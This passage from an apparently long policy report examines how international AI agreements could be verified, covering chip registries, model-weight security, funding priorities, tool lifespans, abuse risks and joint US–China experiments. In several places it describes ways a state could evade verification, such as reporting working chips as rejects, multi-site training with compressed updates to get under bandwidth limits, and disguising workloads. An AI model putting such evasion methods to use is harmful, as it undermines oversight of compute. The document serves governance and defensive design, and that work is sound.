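A registry that the US government keeps for its own purposes won't satisfy China. Chinese verifiers would want to check it against the chip factories' production records, and American verifiers would want to do the same for Chinese chips.

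### Ruling out secret production

A registry can include every known chip and still be useless if a state can make others in secret. Verifiers would not count those chips or know to attach taps or meters to them. Unlike a gap in old sales records, this gap would keep growing for as long as the secret factory ran.

The supply chain is unusually easy to watch because so few companies can do the hardest steps:

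- Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the most advanced ones. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make the less advanced immersion machines that China depends on.
- TSMC, the dominant maker of AI chips, is based in Taiwan, and its US expansion began operating in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, and SMIC makes them in China.
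- AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory placed right next to the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

These companies could start keeping suitable records now. ASML could log the location, servicing and use of each machine. Chip factories could record how many wafers they process, how many chips work, what happens to the rejects and who receives the finished chips. Memory makers could record how many stacks they sell to each customer. Much of this is normal business information, so the main change would be to keep it in a form that a verifier could check later.

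A state might not need a secret factory, because it could report working chips from a known factory as rejects and divert them. Suppose a known factory processes 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI chips, and half of the chips work. It makes 300,000 working chips a month. If it reported that only 45% worked, it could divert 30,000 chips a month, or 360,000 a year. If each diverted chip was as powerful as an H100, that is almost as many as the 2% gap in the world's chips at the end of 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to count the rejects and watch them being destroyed.

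Memory makers' records provide a second check. If each diverted chip needed eight memory stacks, the factory would have to obtain 240,000 extra stacks a month without those records showing it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a public version of this accounting, which estimates how much processor, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. The companies' own figures would be much more precise.

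This check works on China for now because China's memory industry is weak. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest. As Chinese production grows, verifiers will learn less about Huawei's output from foreign companies' records and will need access to Chinese factories. Each lithography machine that goes to China without a lasting record of its use makes verification harder. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likewise warns that delay makes hardware more likely to spread and supply-chain bottlenecks more likely to loosen.

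Factory records also have to identify the real customer. IFP says the US government is choosing not to enforce rules that limit TSMC and Samsung's production of AI chips for possible Chinese front companies in other countries. Even if a factory counted these chips accurately, they could still end up somewhere unknown.

### Keeping model weights in a few places

An agreement might restrict how people use an existing model, for example by banning its use for AI research. A verifier would have to monitor every copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in the data centre where the developer trained it and perhaps a few others, and monitoring those sites closely. They warn that monitoring inference may be impossible without strong security.

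Model weights are easy to carry. A model with 400 billion weights of four bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Three H100s have enough memory to hold it, so a thief could run it on a single server, with far fewer chips than the thousands that most verification methods are designed to detect. A thief could also send it over a network quickly. At the 600 gigabits per second that Cankaya estimated for a data centre with 200,000 chips, the whole model would equal less than three seconds of ordinary traffic.

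In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

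Citing that report, Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve. Leading companies were still well short of it in August 2026, when IFP reported that AI companies could not prevent well-resourced, state-backed attackers from stealing model weights. By RAND's definitions, this puts the companies below SL4.

RAND has since written guidelines for data centres that would meet SL4 and SL5. IFP wants the government to build a prototype, and cites RAND's estimate of $37–50 million for a small demonstration and $277–345 million for a larger facility. Leading AI companies should be able to afford this. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

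Changing how companies work may be harder than paying for the building. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, so their models run in many data centres they don't operate. To keep the weights in only two or three places, they would have to give up some of that capacity or move a lot of hardware. It would be easier to design a new model's data centres around this limit than to withdraw a model that already serves a billion people.

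Under an agreement, the verifier also has to know that the developer's own government hasn't copied the weights. Ordinary company security, which protects against thieves, doesn't address this, because a government could order employees to let it take a copy. The site would need safeguards that the verifier could inspect, and they would have to be in place from the start of training, since a later inspection can't prove that nobody copied the weights earlier.

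Even perfect security wouldn't cover models whose weights developers publish. 80,000 Hours notes that most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best published models had lagged the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. If that continues, keeping a model's weights secret would delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months. An agreement to monitor inference would have to stop developers from publishing dangerous models and thieves from stealing them.

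Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. But the weights are more valuable than the answers because whoever has them can run the model without limits or train it further. If a company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, IFP expects rivals to prioritize stealing its weights.

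### The case against centralising compute early

Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments go beyond keeping records and concentrate chips in fewer countries and data centres. Governments could expand export controls and offer small owners, such as universities and startups, tax breaks or cheap computing if they put their chips in large data centres. A verifier would then have fewer sites to visit and fewer governments to persuade.

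This has drawbacks even if no agreement follows. Universities and startups would lose some control over their own equipment and would depend on companies that are short of capacity. Amazon says it won't be able to meet demand this year or next. The verifier might also gain little, since five companies' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years without any such policy.

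That trend is also concerning because whoever controls the few remaining sites could decide which researchers, businesses and countries get to use advanced AI. IFP lists concentrated power among the risks of automated AI research, because a leading company could keep much stronger models for itself than it offers the public. Centralising compute to make such a company easier to inspect could also make it more powerful.

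Restricting exports can push other countries to build their own supply. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken NVIDIA, at least on paper, as the main source of AI computing power in China after the United States tightened its controls. This is limited evidence that the controls increased Chinese supply, since Huawei could have gained share simply because NVIDIA's official sales stopped, and 80,000 Hours reports that the United States still makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But to protect its own industry, China has also told its companies to hold off buying NVIDIA's H200, even though the United States now allows the sales. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that broader controls might speed up China's chip production and reduce American influence elsewhere, though they are unsure by how much.

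In 2025 the United States withdrew the AI Diffusion rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, one of the government's objections was that the rule would complicate diplomacy with important partners. An agreement on AI would need many of those partners to admit inspectors.

Export controls can also make records less complete, because buyers who would have received invoices in a legal sale now have a reason to hide where their chips came from. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase in smuggling in 2025 to tighter rules. Enforcement can reduce smuggling, though. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours, although some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

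Governments could get much of the benefit of centralising chips, with less risk, by tracking them where they are. A registry is cheap to start and easy to abandon, whereas a university that has given up its data centre can't quickly rebuild it. Centralising can even make verification harder, depending on where the chips go. A government worried about theft of model weights might move its best models to a military base, but Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities because foreign inspectors would have much more trouble getting in.

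## How should research be ranked when nobody knows when it will be needed?

About 50 people work on technical AI verification, so starting one project usually means postponing another. Funders must judge how useful each tool would be, whether it will work, and whether it will be ready before governments need it. Published criteria help with the first two judgments but much less with timing.

### Published criteria

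Baker and colleagues looked for research problems that passed four filters. A problem had to be fairly hard, and to have received little work for its difficulty. Solving it had to be important for verification, and the result couldn't be a technology that governments could easily abuse. Eleven problems passed:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Features inside AI chips | Seeing through disguised workloads; matching scanned chips to their designs; open security circuits; adoption by leading chip companies |
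| Network taps | Analysing the traffic between chips; suitable taps; small clusters that both sides can guard |
| Sensors and re-running | Detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run; predicting workloads' efficiency and power use; suitable sensors; tamper-proof server enclosures |

Difficulty is a reason to prioritize a problem. Easy problems can wait until governments want the answer, but a hard one may take years to solve even with plenty of money.

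Baker and colleagues left several problems off their list. They thought that counting chip-hours and storing sensitive data needed little new research, and many people already work on testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Only distinguishing training from inference seemed too crude for most rules, partly because developers increasingly use inference to write training data. Lie detection failed the abuse filter. Because of the four filters and because the research was unclassified, the list also includes no problems for whistleblowing, interviews or intelligence work, so it isn't a ranking of all verification methods.

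The Institute for Progress uses a different set of tests, which it wrote for AI policies in general. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
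- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse

Fist, Khan and colleagues chose these tests because they aren't certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, as they explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the same work. The tests are good at ruling out bad ideas. A tap on a data centre's outside cables does well because it is cheap and doesn't interfere with permitted work. A bandwidth limit does less well if it is so strict that a data centre can no longer generate video. But 23 policies pass all five tests, and a funder with a few million dollars still has to choose among the research projects they contain.

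The Institute for Progress also wants a consortium of government and industry to decide which properties of AI workloads it needs to verify and when the technology must be ready. Nobody can be sure of that date, but a funder can still compare projects across a range of possible dates.

### Working with an uncertain date

Suppose that a funder makes these guesses about when governments will first need a new verification tool:

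| Year of first need | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 10% |
| Later or never | 20% |

A retrofit that takes two years will be ready at the end of year 2 if work starts now. It will be in time if the need first arises in year 3 or later. The chance of that is 20 + 15 + 10 + 20 = 65%, or lower if some of the last 20% is "never". If the funder waits a year, the retrofit will also miss a need that arises in year 3, so the chance falls to 45%.

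A new chip that takes four years has at most a 30% chance of being in time. Waiting a year reduces that to 20%.

If a tool takes L years to develop, starting a year later raises the chance that it arrives too late by the probability that governments first need it in year L + 1. The slowest project is therefore not always the most urgent. The chip takes twice as long as the retrofit, but a year's delay raises its chance of being late by only half as much, because governments will probably need the chip before it is ready even if the funder starts now.

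The funder also has to consider how much each tool would help and how likely it is to work. Suppose the retrofit scores 6 out of 10 for importance and has a 60% chance of technical success, while the chip scores 10 but has a 30% chance. Multiplying these gives 3.6 for the retrofit and 3.0 for the chip. With a year's delay, the retrofit then loses 3.6 × 0.20 = 0.72 points and the chip loses 3.0 × 0.10 = 0.30. If the funder can start only one project this year, it should start the retrofit.

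The answer changes if governments need the tools later. This table moves all the dates back by up to three years and leaves everything else the same:

| When the need arises | Retrofit in time if started now | Points lost by waiting a year | Chip in time if started now | Points lost by waiting a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 65% | 0.72 | 30% | 0.30 |
| 1 year later | 85% | 0.72 | 45% | 0.45 |
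| 2 years later | 100% | 0.54 | 65% | 0.60 |
| 3 years later | 100% | 0 | 85% | 0.60 |

The chip becomes slightly more urgent with a two-year shift. With a three-year shift, delaying the retrofit by a year does no harm, while delaying the chip still does a lot of harm.

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for full automation of AI research, while a simple METR model cited by the Institute for Progress puts the automation of more than 99% of AI research tasks at 2032. Neither is a forecast of when governments will want an agreement. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks, after which governments, including rivals, cooperated fairly quickly. A similar shock from AI could come in any year.

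The ranking of the retrofit and the chip therefore isn't very reliable, since reasonable people could choose dates that reverse it. Quick projects are easier to rank if the need may come soon. Under the original guesses, a tool that takes one year has an 85% chance of being ready in time, and starting a year later lowers that chance by 20 percentage points.

A two-year project can't help if the need arises in the first two years, which has a 35% chance in this example. The Institute for Progress expects that if countries make a deal before the technology is ready, intelligence agencies will have to do much of the checking. It therefore wants the agencies to start locating foreign computing power now.

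### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out any effect that research might have on the date of need. But Scher and Thiergart think that effective verification could help bring about agreements, and *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that investment today can shape what is politically possible later. Suppose the last 20% are all cases in which governments would never reach an agreement. A successful retrofit started now would then be useful in 45% of cases, or in 50% if having it ready persuaded governments to sign in a quarter of the "never" cases. The nuclear record gives only weak evidence for such an effect, but if the effect exists, it is a reason to start early and to show negotiators a working system.

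The calculation also undervalues late tools by counting them as worthless. If a tool that arrives a year late is half as useful, the retrofit's figure rises from 65% to 75% and the chip's from 30% to 37.5%. On the other hand, projects often overrun. If the retrofit is equally likely to take two years or three, its chance of being ready in time falls from 65% to 55%.

Mechanisms also depend on one another. A facility that re-runs workloads needs records from taps, and neither can find chips that nobody declared. Suppose a working system needs taps, a secure facility and a chip registry, with independent chances of success of 80%, 60% and 70%. The chance that all three succeed is only 34%, and the system won't be complete until the slowest one is ready. A funder who scores each part separately could finish two good parts of a system that doesn't work. It is better to score whole systems, then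 look for the part most likely to make each one fail or delay it.

Some components would be useful in several verification systems. Baker and colleagues note that every technical method has to be secure from the software down to the hardware, so different methods might share solutions. A good tamper-proof enclosure therefore deserves a higher rank than its value to any one system would suggest.

A tool's importance also depends on what the verifier already has, because tools can duplicate each other. If one tool catches 80% of unreported jobs at known data centres, adding a second, independent tool that is just as good would raise this to 96%. That increase would be of little use if hidden data centres were much harder to detect.

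### Should researchers bet on retrofits?

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that a field with little time has to make some strategic bets instead of keeping all its options open. Cankaya, who wrote it, thinks the lack of a shared vision is holding the field back and that clear goals would make it easier to hire and raise money. Cankaya bets on retrofits instead of new chips, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup to re-running workloads.

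After a workshop of about 40 people initiated by the Future of Life Institute, Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that a consensus on what to build was emerging. But the wider field is still working on several approaches. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers that covered confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, recomputation, analog sensors and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system does what its designers intended.

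The Institute for Progress favours "multiple parallel bets" because the work is urgent and different organisations have different strengths. Baker and colleagues describe six independent layers, which would also require work on several methods.

The two sides disagree partly about how much a second team would add to a project that already has one. Suppose a funder has two teams, and one is working on the retrofit from the earlier example, with a 60% chance of success. If the second team joins it, that chance might rise to 70%. The retrofit has a 65% chance of being in time, so the chance of having a working tool in time would be about 46%. If the second team works on the chip instead, the chance that at least one tool works and is in time is about 43%, so putting both teams on the retrofit is slightly better. But if the second team would raise the retrofit's chance of success only to 65%,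 the two choices are about equal.

Each person added to a project usually helps less than the one before, which suggests staffing the main retrofits properly first, then assigning the remaining researchers to other mechanisms. A small chip team can also do useful work on paper and in simulation before anyone has to pay for manufacturing.

Readers of *A system overview* raised three objections that affect how promising retrofits are. The first is that exact re-running would burden operators. One commenter argued that a single unpredictable component in an operator's software would prevent an exact match, and that any update could introduce one. Operators would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it, which would give them a reason to move work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted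 this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until researchers can verify training. That order is sensible, although it leaves the rule in the US–China example until last.

False alarms, especially from AI inspectors, are a harder problem because a violator can pass off a real alarm as another false one. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier with unclear evidence first ask for an explanation, then take more samples at the suspicious site, then ask to see more of the prover's code or data. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI data centres during the investigation. These steps would settle many cases, but they would be unworkable if the system raised several alarms a day. Researchers should therefore measure the false-alarm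 rate early, since a tool with a high rate may be useless even if it catches every violation.

The third objection is that retrofits cover only the data centres the verifier knows about. Cankaya agrees that chip tracking is essential but leaves it out of the design, arguing that the solutions are more political than technical. A funder can't leave it out, because a state that could hide enough chips would have no reason to tamper with a tap.

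### How long would a tool stay useful?

A verification tool can be ready in time and still stop working soon afterwards. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, so verification would have to keep working for about a decade.

The main threat is that violations get smaller. The computation needed for a given AI ability falls threefold each year, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given ability nearly fourfold each year.

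If a prohibited run needs N chips today, the verifier can't reliably detect the use of fewer than M, and the number needed falls by a factor of a each year, then the verifier can detect the run for another ln(N/M) / ln(a) years. For a run that needs 100,000 chips today, this gives:

| Smallest use the verifier can detect | Years left at a threefold yearly fall | Years left at a twofold yearly fall |
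|---|---|---|
| 5,000 chips | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 chips | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 100 chips | 6.3 | 10.0 |

These years are counted from today, so the lead time must be subtracted from them. At the threefold rate, a two-year retrofit that can detect only the use of 5,000 or more chips would be useful for about eight months. A four-year chip programme that could detect the use of 100 chips would be useful for more than two years, but one with the 5,000-chip limit would be obsolete before it was ready. Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features and network taps might eventually detect small-scale use, because they can record exactly what each chip does. They doubt that power sensors could, because a small job's power use would fall within the margin of error.

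Distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, makes a violation harder to detect but no smaller. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split evenly among 20 data centres. Each site would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than ten megawatts. A state could afford the run even if splitting it made it 30% more expensive. A verifier looking for very large buildings would miss it, but one with a complete chip registry would still find 100,000 chips missing.

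Bandwidth limits are also vulnerable to distributed training. In Scher and Thiergart's example, which uses Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much communication between groups of chips as answering users in text. But researchers have found ways to narrow the gap:

- Each group can train separately for 100 steps before sharing its results, which cuts communication about 100-fold. Experiments on models with up to about a billion weights found only a modest loss of performance.
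- The groups can compress what they share, which cuts it by roughly another 100 times. The evidence for this comes from adjusting existing models, not from training new ones.

If both methods worked together on a large model, training would need only about 13 megabytes per second, around 150 times as much as inference. Scher and Thiergart's example limit of 125 kilobytes per second would still slow this training about 100-fold. So the limit could last for some time, but negotiators would need the right to tighten it.

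Multi-site training is also difficult to monitor with network taps. Cankaya calls it a "tricky edge case" because the links between data centres carry a lot of data and are hard to secure. Cankaya proposes sampling those links at random, and expects data centres to become large enough that honest developers won't need more than one. A violator might still prefer several, since smaller sites are easier to hide.

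Tools might last longer than the table suggests, for two reasons. More computing power still produces better models, so a rule that covers only the most capable models of its time might keep a high threshold. Sudden leaps in efficiency also seem to be rare. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion of *AI 2040*, argues that few radical new designs have worked with far less computing power than leading models use. Even without such leaps, ordinary efficiency gains would be enough to defeat a tool that can detect chips only when thousands are used together.

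More capable AI could also help attackers. Scher and Thiergart note that security experts currently treat an operation by about 1,000 skilled people, working for years with up to $1 billion, as the most serious threat. With AI at the level of human experts, a state might use the equivalent of 100,000 people. Engineers can patch software in response, but they can't easily change a circuit in a million chips.

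All of this favours tools that people can update. With taps like those in *A system overview*, a verifier can change what it looks for without replacing the hardware, which would also help if negotiators agreed on an unexpected rule. But the taps must collect enough detail for checks that nobody has planned yet.

### Could the tools be abused?

Governments would be interested in detailed records of AI use for reasons unrelated to an agreement. Network taps, for example, require the operator to store users' conversations, and the operator's own government could demand to read them. Deleting records sooner would reduce this danger, but would also prevent verifiers from reanalysing old traffic with better methods.

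Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. They suggest keeping data confidential during checks, restricting what taps and sensors can do, and checking only large-scale computing. They also want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Applying the rules only to large-scale computing protects ordinary people the most. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the *AI 2040* plan, points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, so rules on such chips wouldn't apply to phones or laptops. It also notes that combining hundreds of small chips to match one H100 is very inefficient.

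This protection may weaken over time. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming processors have as much raw computing power as 33 H100s. A verifier checking the use of a few dozen AI chips might therefore also have to make sure that nobody was secretly collecting gaming hardware. If an agreement started with a threshold of 5,000 H100s and cut it to a third each year to keep up with better algorithms, the threshold would reach 33 in about four and a half years. Gaming processors work together much less well than AI chips, so the real problem would come later, but a threshold that keeps falling will eventually reach equipment that people have at home. Governments should decide in advance how far it can fall, even if some violations then go undetected.

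Some research is best avoided altogether because of the risk of abuse, as Baker and colleagues concluded about lie detection. For the rest, a funder could consider what each tool would let a government do if it ignored the safeguards. A bandwidth limit would reveal nothing about what users wrote and a power meter would reveal very little, while a tap that stores traffic could reveal all of it. The tap may still be worth building because it can check many more kinds of rule, but work on restricting access to its records should then start at the same time as work on the device.

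## Who would build and test these tools, and could rivals do it together?

IFP optimistically counts 50 people in the field, about six years after it began. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates the start to a 2020 paper in which researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks called for experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to help make AI development verifiable. Dividing the 50 people evenly among the eleven open problems that Baker and colleagues list would put four or five on each.

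Funding is also short. Funders gave $4.1 million to FlexHEG projects in 2024 and announced $2–10 million in 2025. The whole field has more, since FlexHEGs are only one approach, but even $10 million would not buy the cluster that IFP considers ideal for building prototypes.

Small companies are building some of these tools. Amodo Design, the hardware firm behind several prototypes described earlier, is assembling a pilot system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system combines network taps with DiFR, the test that compares a re-run with the original while tolerating rounding differences. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team attacks verification tools. The red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures, so outsiders have more reason to believe the results than if Lucid had tested its own work.

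### What AI company employees asked for

The July 2026 letter to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier", could bring more people into the field. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, ask the government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They argue that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that tools to coordinate a slowdown don't exist yet. They don't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

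The signatories disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* collects some of their comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would prefer the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

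This leaves engineers without a specification. Amodo says that builders need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. Its three examples of such claims are that certain chips only do inference, that they run a particular model which has passed certain tests, and that a training run uses agreed code and data. Bandwidth limits, for instance, would help only with the first.

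The signatories could also help directly. If one in 26 of them moved to verification, the field would double in size. They know what real AI workloads look like, which outsiders have to guess, and their employers own the hardware that prototypes need. But the letter is only a request for government help, so it doesn't commit any company to lend staff or chips.

### Saving the best attackers for the best designs

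Few people can build these devices, and even fewer can attack them as well as a state could. Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot programmes and red-teaming that focuses on proposals engineers have already developed. Companies could run the pilots voluntarily or with national AI safety institutes. The red teams could come from companies, intelligence agencies or a government contest. Mass production makes sense only after a design has survived their attacks.

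Suppose ten teams each propose a device, and one group of expert attackers needs three months to test each one. Testing all ten would take two and a half years. If cheap pilots first show that seven of the devices can't keep up with real traffic or raise too many false alarms, the experts can test the other three in nine months. Leaving manufacture until last also saves money. If a factory made 1,000 taps at $10,000 each before someone found a fatal flaw, the mistake could cost up to $10 million, more than twice the FlexHEG grants of 2024.

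The order shouldn't be too strict, though. An experienced attacker can sometimes see from a drawing that a design won't work, which could save a team from wasting a year piloting it. A few days of expert review at the start would catch some of these mistakes without taking much of the attackers' time.

### A consortium, prizes and a contest

IFP notes that no organisation has a mandate to ensure verification tools are ready if governments need them soon. In August 2026 it proposed an AI Verification Consortium, to be led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models. The consortium would set goals and deadlines, give grants to technical teams, and tell diplomats what the tools could and couldn't check.

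Philanthropists could set it up alone, but IFP gives three reasons to involve the government from the start. Rival AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads, only governments know which agreements they might want, and official backing would make the technology more credible. CAISI would need to grow to do this well. IFP wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year for all its work.

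One of the consortium's first jobs would be to provide shared hardware. If five teams each bought a rack for $3 million, they would spend $15 million on machines that might sit idle while engineers redesigned their devices. AI companies and cloud providers could instead donate a few racks for the teams to use in turn. The teams would need permission to open the machines and even break them, which an ordinary cloud company wouldn't allow.

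The consortium would also offer prizes for problems with a clear goal, such as identifying workloads from power readings or making cryptographic proofs faster. A funder pays only if someone succeeds, so even an ambitious prize carries little financial risk for the funder. Competitors would bear that risk instead, because they would receive no hardware or money in advance, so the prizes suit software and mathematics much better than tamper-resistant enclosures.

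For complete systems, IFP proposes a contest in which teams try to cheat one another:

1. The consortium asks AI companies and governments which agreements they might want.
2. Teams from companies, national AI institutes or elsewhere submit designs, and expert judges look for ways to defeat them on paper.
3. The best teams each get full control of a small cluster and a budget for developing tools, and run real AI workloads.
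4. The teams make mock agreements with one another and install tools to verify them.
5. Prizes go to teams that secretly break an agreement without getting caught, and to teams that prove another team broke one.

A team that builds a weak tool would lose to a team that exploits it, so both would learn quickly. Each cluster would use less than a megawatt, enough for roughly 800 H100s. Clusters of this size are large enough to test taps and enclosures, but too small to show how compute accounting works across a site with 100,000 chips.

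A contest is better at finding flaws in a tool than at proving it has none. If 20 attempts to cheat all fail, the true success rate of such attempts could still, statistically, be as high as 14%. That figure applies only to attackers like the contestants. A state could put 1,000 experts to work for years, and an intelligence agency that entered the contest might save its best attack for a real agreement.

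IFP also wants the consortium to coordinate a pilot data centre in which every part is verifiable, because components that work separately may not work together. Confidential computing and network taps, for example, might not. IFP expects it to take several pilots to produce a complete one, and wants intelligence agencies to look for ways around each. DARPA would fund complete prototypes, as it once funded Project Vela. The National Science Foundation would fund the underlying science, which needs equipment too expensive for most university laboratories.

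The government has shown little public sign of taking up these proposals. It has signed a one-page accord on superintelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Meta and xAI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that nothing in the accord is legally binding. The companies "believe" that each "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. Their firmest promise is to meet regularly to set standards. According to Engadget's *Microsoft's president says AI is less regulated than a carton of milk*, the accord relies on self-regulation and "independent auditors".

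Those meetings could grow into something like IFP's consortium, because they bring most of the necessary companies together. But Beijing may not accept an auditor who satisfies the White House. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that AI researchers often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian, while arms control treaties let rivals check each other. A consortium could easily make the same mistake by building tools that American companies accept because American courts back them, a reassurance China would not have.

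### Why China distrusts American chip tracking

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20 chips it sold in China contained backdoors. The regulator pointed to calls from American lawmakers for exported chips to include tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any backdoors.

The suspicion is understandable even if NVIDIA was telling the truth. The tracking is meant to enforce export controls against China, which gets no matching information about chips in America. If Congress also required the operating licences that Bill Foster plans to propose, a location feature could become part of a system for switching chips off.

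This is a problem for IFP's plan. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and IFP counts this as an advantage because the department understands chips. Its report also recommends tightening those controls and extending America's lead. A Chinese official who read it would find verification research, export enforcement and competition with China in one programme, with American intelligence agencies testing the equipment. Even if the engineering were excellent, China would have to assume that those agencies had kept some flaws secret.

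Research on export controls can still help with an agreement, since keys that smugglers can't extract would be useful for both. But the United States should keep the two programmes separate where it can, and treat any device developed for export controls as a starting point that Chinese engineers may want to redesign or replace. A tool is easier to accept if both countries install it on the same terms than if only the buyer has to.

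### Experiments that rivals could run together

The United States and the Soviet Union once tested verification tools on each other's territory. In 1974 they signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States didn't ratify it, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In 1988 they held two Joint Verification Experiments, one in Nevada and one at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Scientists from both countries measured the same explosions with their own instruments. The treaty took effect in 1990 with new rules on verification. The experiments weren't the only reason, since relations were improving generally, but they gave negotiators shared measurements to discuss.

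Amodo cites these experiments as a model for AI. An AI version could be cheap and reveal almost nothing sensitive. Each country would set up a rack of its own chips and run openly available models. Visiting engineers would attach taps and power meters, and the host would run 20 jobs, tossing a coin before each to choose between training and inference. The visitors would write down which jobs they thought were training. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. In a second round, the host could try to disguise the training. Neither country would have to export AI chips or show the other a valuable model.

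Such an experiment would need political approval, and Panda argues that politics, more than technology, has been the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification. The obvious place to propose it is the US–China dialogue on AI that followed the presidents' May 2026 summit. IFP wants the government to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes to work together on the technology. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over chips, talent and military uses makes the talks vulnerable to worries about each side's intentions and access. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has described a narrower purpose of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, which the two governments could work on without checking each other's data centres.

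Researchers can begin with a smaller step, which is to write together the claims that the tools would check. This costs little, gives away no technology and would supply the specification that builders lack. In a paper published in November 2026 by the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western authors, draw on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together. They start by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, "Neither side will secretly train a dangerous model" is too vague to test, but engineers could test the claim that "no group of more than 1,000 chips at this site exchanged training updates in March." The paper then discusses three complementary ways to check such claims, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and considers how the two countries could do research that both would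 trust.

Chinese interest extends beyond that paper. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong argues for records that reveal tampering and safety tests that third parties can repeat. Dong also points to cryptographic proofs that keep a model's weights and data hidden. These are academics' opinions, and neither government has to follow them. Shih and colleagues say a practical arrangement will require work with public authorities and companies.

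### How much should researchers publish?

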